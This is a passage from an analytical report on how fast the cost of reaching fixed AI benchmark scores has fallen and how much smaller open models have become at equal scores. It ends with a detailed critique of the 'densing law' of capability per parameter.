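The two results support each other, but they show slightly different things. Roodman and Bye compare the same score at different ages, while the MIT groups compare different scores over the same 19 months. In that period the high scores were also the new ones, so the MIT data can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of age. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers may have relied more on certain techniques for the stronger models, such as mixture-of-experts designs or distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs). Another possible explanation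 is that the models that met the lowest scores already cost a few cents per million tokens, which left less to cut.

The 31× figure is also less reliable than it looks because a group near the top of the scale contains only recent models. In the group that scored between 40% and 60%, the price dropped so suddenly that Gundlach and colleagues don't consider the trend line a good fit.

One study, by Zhu, finds no clear decline in three market-wide indices of the price per completed task. All twelve intervals reported for the indices include zero. Two limitations weaken this as evidence against a decline. First, Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month, which affects two thirds of the observations. Second, the indices include only 14 of the 87 models that set cost records in Emberson and Roodman's data,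 so they provide little evidence about how fast the records fell. Zhu acknowledges that these data can't test the 13× estimate.

### Coding benchmarks and the newest models

Programming tests show some of the fastest declines in cost. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code, receives the results and tries again, up to five times. In June 2023, GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, matched GPT-4's score for about $0.0014 per task, a fall of more than 400-fold.

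Overall, the cost of reaching a given score on WeirdML has halved about every two months, which is a fall of roughly 65× a year. To estimate this trend, the benchmark's developers tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score from 5% to 55%, in steps of five points. They divided each cost by the cost when a model first reached that score, then fitted one line to the logarithms of all the resulting ratios.

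This rate depends on the fitting method. An ordinary regression, which assumes all the error is in the costs, gives a halving time of 2.4 months, or a 33× fall per year. A regression that assumes all the error is in the dates gives 1.7 months, or about 145× per year. The two-month figure allows for both kinds of error, in proportions the developers had to choose. Many of the same models also set records for different scores, so the scores provide much less independent evidence than the same number of separate measurements would.

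The developers ran the models in the summer of 2025 and assigned the costs they measured then to the models' release dates. This usually doesn't distort the results for companies that sell their own models, because they rarely change their prices, but hosts of open-weight models do cut theirs. The cost per task fell from GPT-4's level by about 60× a year if Llama 3.3 70B already cost $0.0014 per task at its release, or by about 21× a year if hosts only reached that price in mid-2025.

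Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, gives similar results with ordinary regression: a halving every 2.4 months, or 31× a year. With only about a year of data, the other methods give halving times of 1.4 and 1.0 months, and the 1.0-month figure would mean a fall of more than 3,000× a year. The agreement between the two ordinary regressions is the useful result. Both benchmarks start each series when a score is first reached, which is why their rates are well above the 13× average and should be close to the early part of Roodman and Bye's curve.

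Some evidence suggests that the decline has continued in 2026. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August blog post by Benjamin Dichter of the scientific software company CatalystNeuro, uses Artificial Analysis data to estimate that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, and that the decline was speeding up. Zhu's index of token prices, however, showed no clear movement between January and July. These findings could both be right if the cheapest capable models improved quickly, or used fewer tokens, while list prices across the market did not change. The blog post is weaker evidence than the larger studies, though, and its estimate covers only one year.

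In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task, a nearly sevenfold fall. If the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra's highest setting, which cost $6.24 per task, the newer model costs about $0.94. GPT-6 Astra had shared first place only about two months earlier, which is too short a period for a meaningful annual rate. Starting from the highest setting also makes the fall look larger, because customers pay a great deal there for the last few points. At its lowest setting, GPT-6 Astra cost only $1.42 per task.

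### Reconciling the estimates

The rates differ partly because most of the high ones describe newly reached scores. Studies that start each series at a new record find declines in cost of 30× a year or more, while studies that average over scores of all ages find between 5× and 13×. Including models that were never the cheapest for their score lowers the rate further, to between about 2× and 7× in the MIT data. For a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, the best single estimate is probably near 10× a year, with much larger savings in the first year after a capability appears. That estimate comes mostly from mathematics and science questions with known answers. Evidence on longer tasks is still limited, and the MIT interval for SWE-bench Verified is wide enough to include no decline.

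| Estimate | Period | Annual reduction factor | Why it is high or low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erol and colleagues, MATH-500 and AIME 2024 | May 2024 to February 2025 | 24.5× and 3.23× | Score not fixed; human fallback; rate excludes the curve's constant term |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond, mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5.3×, 11.7× and 4.7× | Average over old and new scores; frontier models only |
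| Same study, highest and lowest GPQA Diamond groups | April 2024 to November 2025 | 31× and 1.7× | High scores were new, low scores were old |
| Roodman and Bye, average of five benchmarks | 2023 to 2026 | 13× | Cheapest model and setting for each score |
| Same study, new scores and two years later | 2023 to 2026 | 75× and 4.7× | Same scores at different ages |
| WeirdML | June 2023 to August 2025 | About 65× (33× to 145×) | Each series starts at a new record; depends on fitting method |
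| Aider Polyglot | About one year to mid-2025 | 31× by ordinary regression | Each series starts at a new record; short period |
| CatalystNeuro | Year to August 2026 | About 30× | One year only; company blog |
| Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Sol against GPT-6 Astra | September to November 2026 | Not annualized; 6.7-fold in total | One pair of models; very new score |
| Zhu, price per completed task | To July 2026 | No decline established | Few record-setting models; token counts measured once |

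## How much smaller have models become at the same score?

Some of the fall in cost comes from models that reach an old score with fewer parameters. Among open-weight models, reductions of four- to ninefold in less than a year are easy to find, though one widely quoted comparison, which gives a 142-fold reduction in two years, is too high. It is harder to say whether frontier models have shrunk too, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their parameter counts.

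### PaLM and Phi-3-mini

The 142-fold figure comes from the *AI Index 2025* (2025), an annual survey by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It names Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, as the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU in 2022. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had passed the same threshold with 3.8 billion. In Gradient Flow's interview *The State of AI in 2025* (2025), the survey's editor dates the two models to May 2022 and May 2024, which makes the reduction about 12-fold a year.

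Shortly before Google announced PaLM, DeepMind's Chinchilla had passed 60% with fewer parameters. It had 70 billion and scored 67.5% in March 2022. Measured from Chinchilla, the reduction is 18-fold, or about 4× a year. Much of the 142-fold reduction is therefore due to PaLM being larger than it needed to be. DeepMind had found that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, and PaLM was one of the largest.

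Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the open model Olmo 3.1 Think 32B performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, including AIME 2025, with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But the accompanying AIME chart shows Olmo 3 at 78.1% and Grok 4 at 92.7%, a difference of four or five of the 30 problems. The pair therefore wouldn't count as a match under the fixed-threshold method.

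### Open-weight models since 2025

Some models of different sizes match more closely on harder tests. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a 33-billion-parameter model that scored 62% on GPQA Diamond. It was a version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. Four months later, DeepSeek did the same with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen, which scored 61%. In Epoch AI's data the two also tie at 74% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and are one point apart on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

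For 2026, the best comparisons use that index. Artificial Analysis has revised it, so scores are only comparable within a version. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) gave a score of 30 to the July 2025 version of Alibaba's flagship Qwen3, which has 235 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 4 26B scored 31 with about a ninth as many parameters.

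In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the 27-billion-parameter model was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and the latest DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. The original V4 Pro had also scored 52 in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). If the index didn't change in between, a model about 60 times smaller matched the original V4 Pro's score four months later.

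| Score matched | Larger model | Smaller model | Reduction in total parameters | Reduction in active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, above 60% | Chinchilla, 70B (March 2022) | Phi-3-mini, 3.8B (May 2024) | 18× | 18× |
| GPQA Diamond, 61–62% | DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B), 33B (January 2025) | DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B), 8.2B (May 2025) | 4× | 4× |
| Intelligence Index, 30–31 | Qwen3, 235B with 22B active (July 2025) | Gemma 4, 26B with 4B active (by April 2026) | 9× | 5.5× |
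| Intelligence Index, 52 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6T with 49B active (April 2026) | Qwen 3.8, 27B (August 2026) | 59× | 1.8× |

These pairs are hand-picked, so they don't give a typical rate. In the last row, the two models differ 59-fold by one count but less than twofold by the other.

### Total and active parameters

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a mixture of experts, while Qwen 3.8 27B is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The two counts determine different costs:

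memory for the parameters = total parameters × bytes per parameter

arithmetic operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Long inputs add some arithmetic, which this approximation ignores.

*The LLM Parameter Lie* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, with DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters but only 37 billion active for each token. Model hosts and hobbyists often compress parameters to about half a byte each (Epoch AI assumes 0.54 bytes). At 0.54 bytes, Llama needs about 219 gigabytes of memory and DeepSeek V3 about 362. But Llama performs about 810 billion operations per token, and DeepSeek V3 only 74 billion. Whether DeepSeek V3 is the smaller model therefore depends on the measure, since it needs 1.7 times as much memory as Llama but about one-eleventh of the computation.

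Whether total or active parameters are the better measure of size depends on who is running the model. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family includes a dense model with 27 billion parameters and a larger one with 122 billion, of which 10 billion are active. Both score 42 on the index. The dense model needs less than a quarter of the memory, which suits a laptop. The larger one does about a third as much arithmetic per token, which suits a company that can spread the cost of the memory across many simultaneous customers.

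Parameter counts don't include the number of tokens a model writes, and small models can make up for having fewer parameters by reasoning at length. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3.5 27B scores 37 instead of 42 and writes a quarter as many tokens. Gemma 4 31B, which is slightly larger, scores 39 and wrote 39 million tokens during the test, compared with 98 million for Qwen with reasoning on. Multiplying tokens by active parameters shows that Qwen did about 2.2 times as much arithmetic as Gemma to score three points higher.

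### How far behind are models that run on one graphics card?

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI asked how long it takes for frontier performance to reach a single gaming card. They compared trends in the best scores from frontier models and from open models small enough to fit on the best Nvidia card of the time, and calculated the average distance between the two:

| Measure | Average lag |
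|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, and LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% in July 2025.

Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimize for particular benchmarks. The longer lag on LMArena, which has no fixed set of questions, is consistent with that. But the gap on LMArena was closing, since small models were gaining about 125 rating points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models. The three shorter lags are not fully independent, because the Intelligence Index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

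The size limit came from a memory calculation. A card has to hold the model's parameters, a store of intermediate results for the text in progress (the KV cache) and about 2 GiB (binary gigabytes) of overhead. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 22.4 GiB. A 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter takes 13.6 GiB and the cache for 8,000 tokens takes 6.6 GiB, so the total with overhead is about 22.2 GiB, which just fits. The limit for the newer RTX 5090 is about 40 billion parameters, so some of the catching up came from a larger card rather than smaller models.

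Epoch AI notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would expand the cache to about 15 GiB. By the same formula, the largest model that fits would then have about 11 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 25 billion on the RTX 5090, so the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE would not fit on either. Methods for shrinking the cache can recover some of that space.

The calculation errs in the other direction for mixture-of-experts models, because it assumes every parameter must fit on the card. An owner can instead keep most of them in the computer's ordinary memory, though the model then usually runs much more slowly. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes a December test in which Axel Labs ran a 748-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on one RTX 4090 this way. Almost any open model can therefore be said to run on a consumer card if the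 computer has enough memory and the user accepts the slower speed.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research up to October 2026, has no newer estimate of the lag for models that run on consumer graphics cards. It does have newer estimates for open models of any size, which trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in 2026 and by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Those models often need a rack of data-centre chips.

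Individual models suggest that the consumer lag hasn't changed much. By mid-April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B had scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, about eight months after GPT-5 scored 85% in Epoch AI's data. It was further behind the frontier on the Intelligence Index, where it equalled GPT-5 only at the medium reasoning setting. It also did much worse than GPT-5 on a test of factual knowledge, which Artificial Analysis attributes to its small size. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Open-Weight Frontier (May 2026)* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B runs on one RTX 4090 and scores 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, close to DeepSeek V4 Pro's 80.6%. Compressing a model to fit on a card can lower its scores somewhat.

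Models have shrunk faster than at least one forecaster expected. In a 2026 talk written up by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027, and called the estimate conservative. Qwen 3.8 27B is small enough for that card and came within a point of GLM-5.2 on one index in August 2026, though that isn't enough to establish that the two are equally capable.

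Epoch AI concludes from the short lag that new frontier capabilities will probably be available to anyone, without restrictions, within about a year, which limits what regulators can achieve by controlling only the leading companies.

### Did frontier models shrink too?

GPT-4 was the first OpenAI model whose parameter count the company kept secret, as The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* notes. The usual figure of 1.8 trillion is unofficial. Every size given for a later OpenAI, Anthropic or Google frontier model is also an outside estimate.

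The best-known argument that models have shrunk is Ege Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024). Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Models had previously grown about a thousandfold from GPT-1 to GPT-3 and another tenfold to GPT-4.

Erdil inferred the sizes from price and speed. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory to produce text, so a larger model is slower or more expensive to serve:

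| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | at most about 55 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | $10 | 100–150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 |

Erdil then modelled the cost of running GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on Nvidia H200 chips at $3 an hour. A version about an eighth of GPT-4's size could comfortably reach GPT-4o's speed at a plausible markup, so Erdil estimated that GPT-4o has roughly 200 billion parameters, with a possible error of a factor of two either way. The evidence that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is smaller than GPT-4 is weaker, because a very well-optimized system might have served even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price, though without profit. Erdil's lower estimate of Sonnet's size assumes that Anthropic charged well above its costs.

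Llama 3.3 70B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2 both outperformed the original GPT-4 overall, which made it more plausible that OpenAI could have built a much smaller model of the same quality. But the method is better at detecting that a model became cheaper to run than at measuring its total size, because its hypothetical models are scaled-down copies of GPT-4. A design that used a smaller share of its parameters for each token could have the same speed and price with more parameters in total. GPT-4o very probably had fewer active parameters than GPT-4, but it is less certain that it had fewer in total.

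Erdil didn't expect the shrinking to continue, and gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. The evidence since then mostly points to growth. Stanford's 2026 survey lists Grok 4, from July 2025, at 3 trillion parameters. The largest open-weight models, whose sizes are public, have also grown. DeepSeek's models grew from 671 billion parameters in V3 to 1.6 trillion in V4 Pro, although active parameters rose only from 37 to 49 billion. Willison reports that Moonshot's models grew from 1 trillion parameters in Kimi K2 to 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3 a year later.

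By contrast, the analyst firm Omdia estimates that frontier parameter counts have grown only about 5% a year since 2021, according to BizTechReports' *Frontier AI Model Growth Slows as Small Models Scale Up* (2026). Stanford HAI also finds that reported counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but cautions that this probably understates growth because the leading companies stopped reporting them.

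Prices are a poorer guide to size than they were in 2024 because newer chips can serve a larger model for the same money. In July 2026, PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at $12 per million output tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 at $25 and Claude Mythos 5 at $50, all between the prices of GPT-4o and GPT-4. Another method estimates size from how many obscure facts a model can recall. The figures that Alan D. Thompson reproduces put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, but *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* disputes the method. Frontier models most likely shrank in 2023 and 2024 and have since grown larger than GPT-4, but only their developers can confirm this.

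## Does capability per parameter double every three and a half months?

The claim comes from researchers at Tsinghua University and ModelBest, a Chinese company that makes small models. They call it the densing law, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of circuits on a chip grows exponentially. The best small open-weight models have improved very fast, and in mathematics the claimed pace is believable. The exact doubling time is much less certain, because it depends on reference models far smaller than most of the models under study and includes gains from training small models on much more text.

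### From a benchmark score to a density

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective parameter count as the number of parameters a reference model, built to a standard recipe, would need to match its score. Capability density is the effective count divided by the actual count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that matches a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

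Nobody has reference models of every size, so Xiao and colleagues estimated the effective count from two fitted curves. For the first curve, they trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, on between 10 and 60 tokens per parameter. They then measured each model's loss on the benchmark answers, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. Many benchmarks supply only a final answer, so GPT-4o wrote out the reasoning and the loss covers those steps too. The curve has the form

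L = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other four letters are constants that the fit determines. More parameters shrink the first term, and more training data shrinks the second.

Most models this small do no better than guessing on the benchmarks, so they can't show how loss translates into a score. For that, Xiao and colleagues used larger models from the MiniCPM-3 series, including partly trained versions. These had between 0.5 billion and tens of billions of parameters. The second curve is S-shaped:

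S = c / (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

Here S is the score, d is the score a model gets by guessing, and c + d is the highest possible score. The constant l is the loss at the midpoint of the curve, and γ sets the curve's steepness. γ is negative because scores rise as loss falls.

To find a model's effective parameter count, they run both curves backwards. The score gives an estimated loss L̂, and the loss gives a size N̂:

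L̂ = l − (1/γ) × ln(c / (S − d) − 1)

N̂ = ((L̂ − b × D₀^(−β)) / a)^(−1/α)

density = N̂ / N

The formula for size requires an amount of training data, D₀. "Densing Law of LLMs" sets D₀ to one trillion tokens for every model, regardless of how much text its developer used.

### MiniCPM 2.4B and Mistral 7B

The preprint's main example is MiniCPM 2.4B, released on 1 February 2024. Xiao and colleagues say it matches or outperforms Mistral 7B, released on 27 September 2023, with about 35% of the parameters. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for the same performance halves every 2.7 months. MiniCPM's official count leaves out 0.3 billion parameters that represent its vocabulary, and including them lengthens the halving time to about three months.

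The developers' own paper, *MiniCPM* (2024), has scores for both models on all five benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues use:

| Benchmark | MiniCPM 2.4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.5% | 62.7% |
| BBH (logical reasoning) | 36.9% | 41.1% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.0% | 27.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.3% | 45.2% |
| Average | 39.6% | 36.3% |

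MiniCPM is ahead on average only because of HumanEval. Without it, Mistral leads 38.5% to 37.0%. The two models are roughly level overall, but MiniCPM, the smaller one, is clearly better at programming and worse on knowledge.

The comparison also isn't quite like for like. Xiao and colleagues study only base models, those not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions, because fine-tuning data can resemble test questions. MiniCPM barely fits that description, because its developers mixed instruction data into the last stage of pre-training, including programming problems from the practice site LeetCode and questions from school textbooks. They then fine-tuned the model on about 6 billion more tokens of similar material, and the published scores appear to come from the fine-tuned version.

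In one experiment, the developers compared two versions of the 2.4-billion-parameter model, both fine-tuned at the end. Adding the instruction data and other high-quality text to late pre-training raised the MMLU score from 44.6% to 50.9%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7% to 42.3%. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that many base models are now trained on such data and that this makes density estimates inaccurate, but they leave the problem for future work.

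### The published doubling times

The preprint covers 29 open-weight base models, starting with Meta's Llama 1 in February 2023. Llama 1 has a density below 0.1, while Google's Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3 4B reach about 3. Xiao and colleagues fit a line to the record highs only:

ln(ρ_max) = A × t + B

where ρ_max is the highest density so far and t is the time in days. On the first page, A is about 0.007, which gives a doubling time of 99 days, or 3.3 months, and R² is about 0.93 (an R² of 1 would mean that every point lay on the line). In the body of the paper, A is 0.0073, the doubling time is 95 days and R² is 0.912. The difference looks trivial, but the first slope means 12.9× a year and the second 14.4×.

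*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised version in November 2025. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, it covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and finds a doubling time of 3.5 months. That is

2^(12/3.5) = 10.8× a year

so a score that takes 70 billion parameters today should take about 6.5 billion a year from now. It is mildly reassuring that 22 more models changed the rate so little, although the same team used the same general method both times.

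The law describes the densest models available, which are often not the most capable. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the strongest open models of 2024, but it didn't have the highest density. Xiao and colleagues attribute the growth in density largely to more and better training data. For example, Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

### What the authors infer from the law

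If the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves every few months, the cost of running a model with that capability should also fall exponentially. Xiao and colleagues support this with the prices of models that outperform GPT-3.5, which fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 for Gemini 1.5 Flash in August 2024. The price fell 267-fold, halving about every 2.6 months by their estimate. Epoch AI's blended price for Gemini 1.5 Flash is $0.13, which suggests that $0.075 is the price for input alone. Using the blended price reduces the drop to about 150-fold.

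Prices are weak evidence about density. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of these models, and prices fell tenfold in a single step when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023. Xiao and colleagues note that prices fell faster than density rose, and they attribute part of the difference to better software for serving models.

They also combine the law with hardware progress. The computing power available at a given price doubles about every 2.1 years, so they calculate that the effective size of the largest model a chip of fixed price can run doubles every 88 days. Without hardware progress, it would double every 99 days. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the density trend, and any error in that trend would carry over to the forecast.

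More surprisingly, Xiao and colleagues found that only one of five compressed models, Gemma 2 9B, was denser than the model it came from. Developers had compressed the five by distillation or by pruning (removing parts of a trained network). Three were models that Meta or Nvidia derived from Llama 3.1 8B, and two were models that Google distilled from Gemma 2 27B. Xiao and colleagues suspect that developers trained the other four too little after compressing them.

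A model compressed to a quarter of its parameters and a fifth of its effective size is less dense than the original, but it can still be useful because it is much cheaper to run. We can also infer little from the result about distillation that leaves a model's size unchanged. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's outputs, for example, any gain in score raised their density by definition.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for the highest density rather than the highest score. On their figures, a rival model with half the parameters will catch up in about three months, which leaves little time to recover the cost of a very large model.

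### Did density grow faster after ChatGPT?

Xiao and colleagues also report that density growth sped up by 50% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The slope rose from about 0.0048 to 0.0073 a day, which shortened the doubling time from 144 to 95 days and raised the annual growth factor from 5.8× to 14.4×. They suggest the causes were more investment and good small open models that researchers could build on with modest equipment.

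The evidence for a break in the trend is weak. All 29 models in the main study came out after ChatGPT, because most earlier open models couldn't get meaningful scores on the five benchmarks. The earlier slope therefore comes from a separate analysis that uses only MMLU and covers models since GPT-3 that the paper describes as typical. Few models from before ChatGPT scored well above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. Those that did include GPT-3, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, with between 70 and 540 billion parameters. With so few models, leaving one out could easily give the line through the record highs a quite different slope.

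Part of the change in slope may also come from a change in what developers were trying to build. GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM were closed models from companies exploring how much scale could improve their models. After ChatGPT, the densest models were small open ones designed to run cheaply. ChatGPT's release is also a slightly arbitrary dividing line, since Llama 1 came out less than three months later and Meta had probably begun work on it before ChatGPT's release.

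Faster progress on MMLU in particular could also come from training on the test task, which means using knowledge of a benchmark's tasks during training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, don't regard this as cheating, unlike training on the test questions themselves. They compared older and newer models that had used the same amount of training computation. The newer models scored higher on MMLU, but the advantage disappeared after an adjustment for training on the test task. If developers began to do this more around the time of ChatGPT's release, density measured on MMLU would grow faster from then on even if the underlying methods improved at a steady pace.

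Progress may well have accelerated after 2022, given how much more money went into the field, but the 50% figure is too unreliable to use in a forecast.

### How much does the method affect the rate?

The largest extrapolation in the calculation is from the small reference models to the models under study. Xiao and colleagues trained their largest reference model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, on at most 50 billion tokens. A density of 3 for Gemma 2 9B means that it matches a hypothetical reference model with about 27 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. That model would be more than 30 times larger than any they trained for the loss curve, with 20 times as much training data.

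The paper tested its score curve by fitting it to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and the curve predicted quite well the scores of two models with tens of billions. But this test starts from a model's measured loss, so it can't reveal an error in the step from size to loss, where the extrapolation is longest.

If every effective count were twice what it should be, all densities would double and the growth rate would stay the same. An error in the exponent α is more serious because it changes the growth rate. In *MiniCPM*, α averages 0.29 for ordinary text. If the correct value were 0.24, effective counts would grow about a fifth faster on a logarithmic scale, and for models of constant size the doubling time would fall from 3.5 months to 2.9.

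**Training data.** Because D₀ is always one trillion tokens, training a model on more text than that raises its effective parameter count. Suppose, for example, that the two terms of the loss are equal for an 8-billion-parameter reference model trained on one trillion tokens, with the exponents from *MiniCPM* (0.29 for size and 0.23 for data). Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens instead, with no other change, would raise its effective count to nearly 70 billion and its density from 1 to 8.6.

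The formula fails for larger models. By the same arithmetic, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have an effective parameter count of almost 80 trillion. A 120-billion-parameter model would have no effective count, because no reference model of any size could reach its loss with only a trillion tokens. The published densities are far less extreme, so the amount of data probably matters less in the actual fit. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *densing law of llms* raised the same problem for models trained on 18 trillion tokens, and expected it to get worse as training runs grew.

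Whether this is a flaw depends on what density is used for. For someone who wants to run a model on a laptop, a small model trained for longer is better, and density correctly reflects that. But density is misleading as a measure of better methods, because part of the gain comes from extra training. The section on technical changes covers how developers trade size against data.

The S-shaped curve is nearly flat at very high and very low scores, so small differences in score there become large differences in estimated loss. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a rise from 95% to 96% changes the loss almost six times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%, and a rise from 2% to 3% changes it about ten times as much. The low end matters for the early models, since Llama 2 7B scored only 1.8% on MATH and Mistral 7B 5.0%. Converting loss to size magnifies the difference again. With α at 0.29, a 10% cut in the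 first term of the loss raises the effective parameter count by 44%.

A line through record highs can only go up, and the record tends to rise as developers release more models, even without progress. If the density of a typical model never changed, but individual models varied around it by a factor of two in either direction (one standard deviation), the record after 29 releases would on average be about four times the typical density. The rise in the preprint is more than thirtyfold, so luck can't explain most of it, but luck can steepen the line. Fitting the line to records also makes an R² of 0.93 less impressive, because records are much smoother than the data behind them.

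At least three of the preprint's authors list ModelBest as an affiliation, and the team makes the MiniCPM models. MiniCPM-3 4B is one of the two densest models that the preprint names. The reference models use its training text, and the curve that converts loss to score comes from the MiniCPM series. This doesn't mean that the team favoured its own model, but the shared training text makes one result odd. According to Tsinghua University, the central hypothesis is that fully trained models of different sizes have the same density if they are made in the same way. The reference models have a density of 1 by definition, yet MiniCPM-3 4B has a density of 3. Longer training, architectural differences, test-like data late in training or an error in the extrapolation could explain the gap. Better raw text is an unlikely explanation because the models share the same text.

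In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 blog post mainly about another paper, Benjamin and Lawrence call the densing law "very suspect". They object to the tiny in-house reference models and to several uncontrolled confounding factors, and they accuse Xiao and colleagues of using statistical tricks to inflate the significance of the result. They don't specify the tricks, but fitting the trend to record highs is an obvious candidate. They also ask why the law uses parameters rather than computation, since developers could produce the same trend by using ever more computation to train small models.

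Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models, that five benchmarks are too few and that some developers over-optimize for them. They plan to use newly written tests. They also say that, as lengthy reasoning becomes more important, density should compare how much computation models use to answer rather than how many parameters they have. Even so, they expect the law to hold "for a considerable period".

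### Checks with other data

The best answer to the question about computation comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected scores on six benchmarks for about 7,000 open models and model versions released between 2022 and 2026. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pre-training computation, then checked whether that score changed over time.

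On four of the six benchmarks, which test knowledge, science and reasoning, the boundary hardly moved. Most of these checks compare models released only about three months apart, so even steady progress would be hard to see. But the boundary also held for new models up to March 2026. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so if the best attainable score depends only on computation, a model with a tenth of the parameters needs about ten times the training data to reach the same score. Much of the growth in density on these four benchmarks therefore seems to come from longer training.

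Mathematics was the clear exception, where the boundary kept rising. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best score attainable with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of the period their data covers. It rose from 3% to 94% on a set of hard mathematics problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These figures include fine-tuned models, which the densing law leaves out. They support the view that capability per parameter has grown a great deal, but one doubling time can't describe both tests. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026), discussed in the next section, suggests that recall of obscure facts per parameter has not grown at all.

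Estimates based on computation are also much lower than the densing law's rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the pre-training computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, compared with 10.8-fold for parameters. Both rates can be right if, for models of a given ability, parameters fell 10.8-fold a year while training data grew about fourfold. This reconciliation is rough because the two estimates cover periods that barely overlap, but Meta's move from 1.4 to 15 trillion training tokens in little over a year makes such growth in data plausible.

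Pairs of models with nearly equal scores allow a check that needs no reference curve at all. The previous section described three that suit the purpose:

| Larger and smaller model | Time between them | Reduction predicted by a 3.5-month doubling | Actual reduction in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) and DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | 4 months | 2.2× | 4× |
| Qwen3 235B and Gemma 4 26B | About 9 months | 5.9× | 9× total, 5.5× active |
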